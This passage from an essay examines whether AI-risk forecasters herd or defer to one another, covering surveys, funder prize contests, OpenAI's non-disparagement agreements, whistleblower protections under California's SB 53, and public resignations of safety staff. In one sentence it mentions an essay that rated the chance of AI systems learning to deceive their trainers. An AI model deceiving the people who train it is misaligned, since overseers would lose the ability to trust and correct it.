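Respondents made accurate predictions about research, so it is unlikely that they simply knew little about their colleagues. Their mistake about AGI was much like that of the men in Riyadh. A researcher who deferred to what she thought was the majority view would have moved towards a forecast that most of her colleagues did not hold.

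However, Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on one forum, so the sample may differ from the community whose views the respondents were predicting. Respondents may also have been thinking of the field's best-known writers, some of whom did expect AGI soon. The result doesn't show that anyone was afraid to speak, because a few prominent forecasts could have created the wrong impression without any pressure. Forecasts of AGI have also moved earlier since 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what alignment researchers expect now.

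Prominent forecasts attract open disagreement. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in a 2025 post that this was only about 6% likely, although he thought society was badly underprepared for such systems. He thanked Cotra and Kokotajlo, among others, in the post. Reading one another's drafts can help forecasters correct mistakes, but it makes their published forecasts less independent, even when one of them disagrees with everybody else.

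Some funders have offered money for disagreement. In September 2022 the Future Fund, which depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates of AI risk in either direction. FTX collapsed before the contest closed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 to the six winners of a similar contest. One winning essay addressed the common fear that AI systems might learn to deceive the people who train them, and argued that this was less than 1% likely by default.

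The prizes show that a sceptic could win money and attention from people worried about AI. They are weaker evidence about the pressures on someone whose salary comes from the field, since a prize is a single payment and the funder chooses the judges. Researchers could test whether funders penalise disagreement by giving grant reviewers applications that differ only in their view of AI risk.

### Worried staff at AI companies

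Employees who think their own company is taking too much risk may have more to lose by saying so. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred employees from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters named most often in Clarke's survey, refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

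OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause allowing it to do so embarrassed him. Within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from their promise not to criticize the company. Until then, silence from someone who had signed was almost no evidence of their views, because contented and alarmed former employees would both have said nothing. But the terms don't show how many people had criticisms to hold back.

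In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism over risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is direct evidence that some employees thought it risky to be identified as critics, though four people are too few to show how common that view was.

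California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, met some of these demands. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from preventing or punishing certain reports of danger by employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

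The law does not give the same protection to employees who go to a newspaper or whose jobs have nothing to do with safety. Concerns could therefore reach officials without becoming more visible to outsiders. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports, which may give researchers a rough idea of how much dissent outsiders had not seen.

Two people left publicly in autumn 2026. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

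Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Speaking for himself rather than the company, he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His comments show that a senior employee could say such things, but junior staff and employees who think the danger is exaggerated may have less freedom to speak.

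David Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture in *The Atlantic* in October, writing that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices.

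Robinson resigned less than a month after Coxon, but the order alone is not evidence that Coxon influenced him. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and cited events there, including a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though nobody had reported a connection to his departure. Remaining staff might see the dismissals as a warning against dissent or as ordinary enforcement of confidentiality.

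Resignations are also a poor measure of how many colleagues agree. Two public resignations in a year imply about 200 worried employees if one in a hundred worried employees leaves publicly each year, but about 20 if one in ten does. To estimate that rate, someone would have to survey the people who stayed and those who left quietly.

### The herding charge from both sides

Sceptics accuse people who worry about AI of forming a closed group that repeats its leaders' arguments. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that concern about AI risk had developed into a cult, and that some people were paid to spread alarm. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. That might be because its members adopted the conclusion from one another and found reasons later, or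 because they reached it by different routes, which would make their agreement stronger evidence. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Barnett and his colleagues run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate work with AI, so these critics have financial interests too.

People who worry about AI similarly charge that those who dismiss the danger haven't studied the arguments and are repeating what colleagues find comfortable. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote in 2023 that researchers find it painful to think their work might be destructive, and that this tempts them to accept reassuring arguments. Field's finding that many AI researchers barely knew a central idea in AI safety fits the charge. But a researcher who hasn't read the safety literature can still doubt the danger because of her own experience with AI systems, without following anyone.

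Agreement or deference alone would not prove either charge. Clarke's survey and admissions like Benson-Tilsen's are direct evidence that people in the worried group defer to others, but there is little evidence on whether they deferred too much. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group of sceptics whose judgement they rely on. Some would presumably name Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who rejects fears of extinction. The worried group looks more prone to herding partly because its members have studied their own deference, and the lack of a similar survey of sceptics is not evidence that sceptics are more independent.

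Rejecting a view because of who holds it is no more independent than accepting it for that reason. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, replying to Clarke, called such rejection "anti-deference". He gave the example of people in AI safety who expect AGI even sooner after hearing Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, say that these methods can't lead to it. A sceptic who dismisses an argument because Yudkowsky made it is doing the same thing.

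Richard Ngo, interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, said that the field favours people who are concerned about AI risk when giving out jobs and grants. This is selection if they were already concerned when they applied, but the money is distorting what they say if they exaggerate their concern to get a grant or keep quiet about later doubts. Comparing what people wrote before and after they joined the field would help to distinguish the two.

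Pressure within AI safety can also lower the estimates people give. One critic, who thinks the danger is much greater than most funders did, accused Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford of using their influence to promote forecasts that were too reassuring. Someone else recalled a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy, who took early dates for AGI seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would attract others to AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. A participant in a 2020 survey remembered feeling uneasy about giving a high probability because it might make the community look strange, but gave it anyway. These are individual accounts, but they are a reason not to assume that social pressure always makes people more alarmed.

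The AI companies have ties to both sides. Concern about safety played a part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but their employees earn money from building the technology. Three of the people FAR AI interviewed thought the safety community was too close to these companies, whose staff may want their employer to reach AGI first. A company can profit from playing down the danger to avoid regulation, and from talking up the power of its models to attract investors.

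Suppose an employee's job depends on calling AI dangerous, so she would do so 90% of the time whether it was or not. Her warning, like a blind follower's agreement, should not change a listener's estimate of the risk. The same is true of an executive who would call AI safe in either case. Proof that either had a motive would be a reason to ignore what they said about the risk, but not to believe the opposite.
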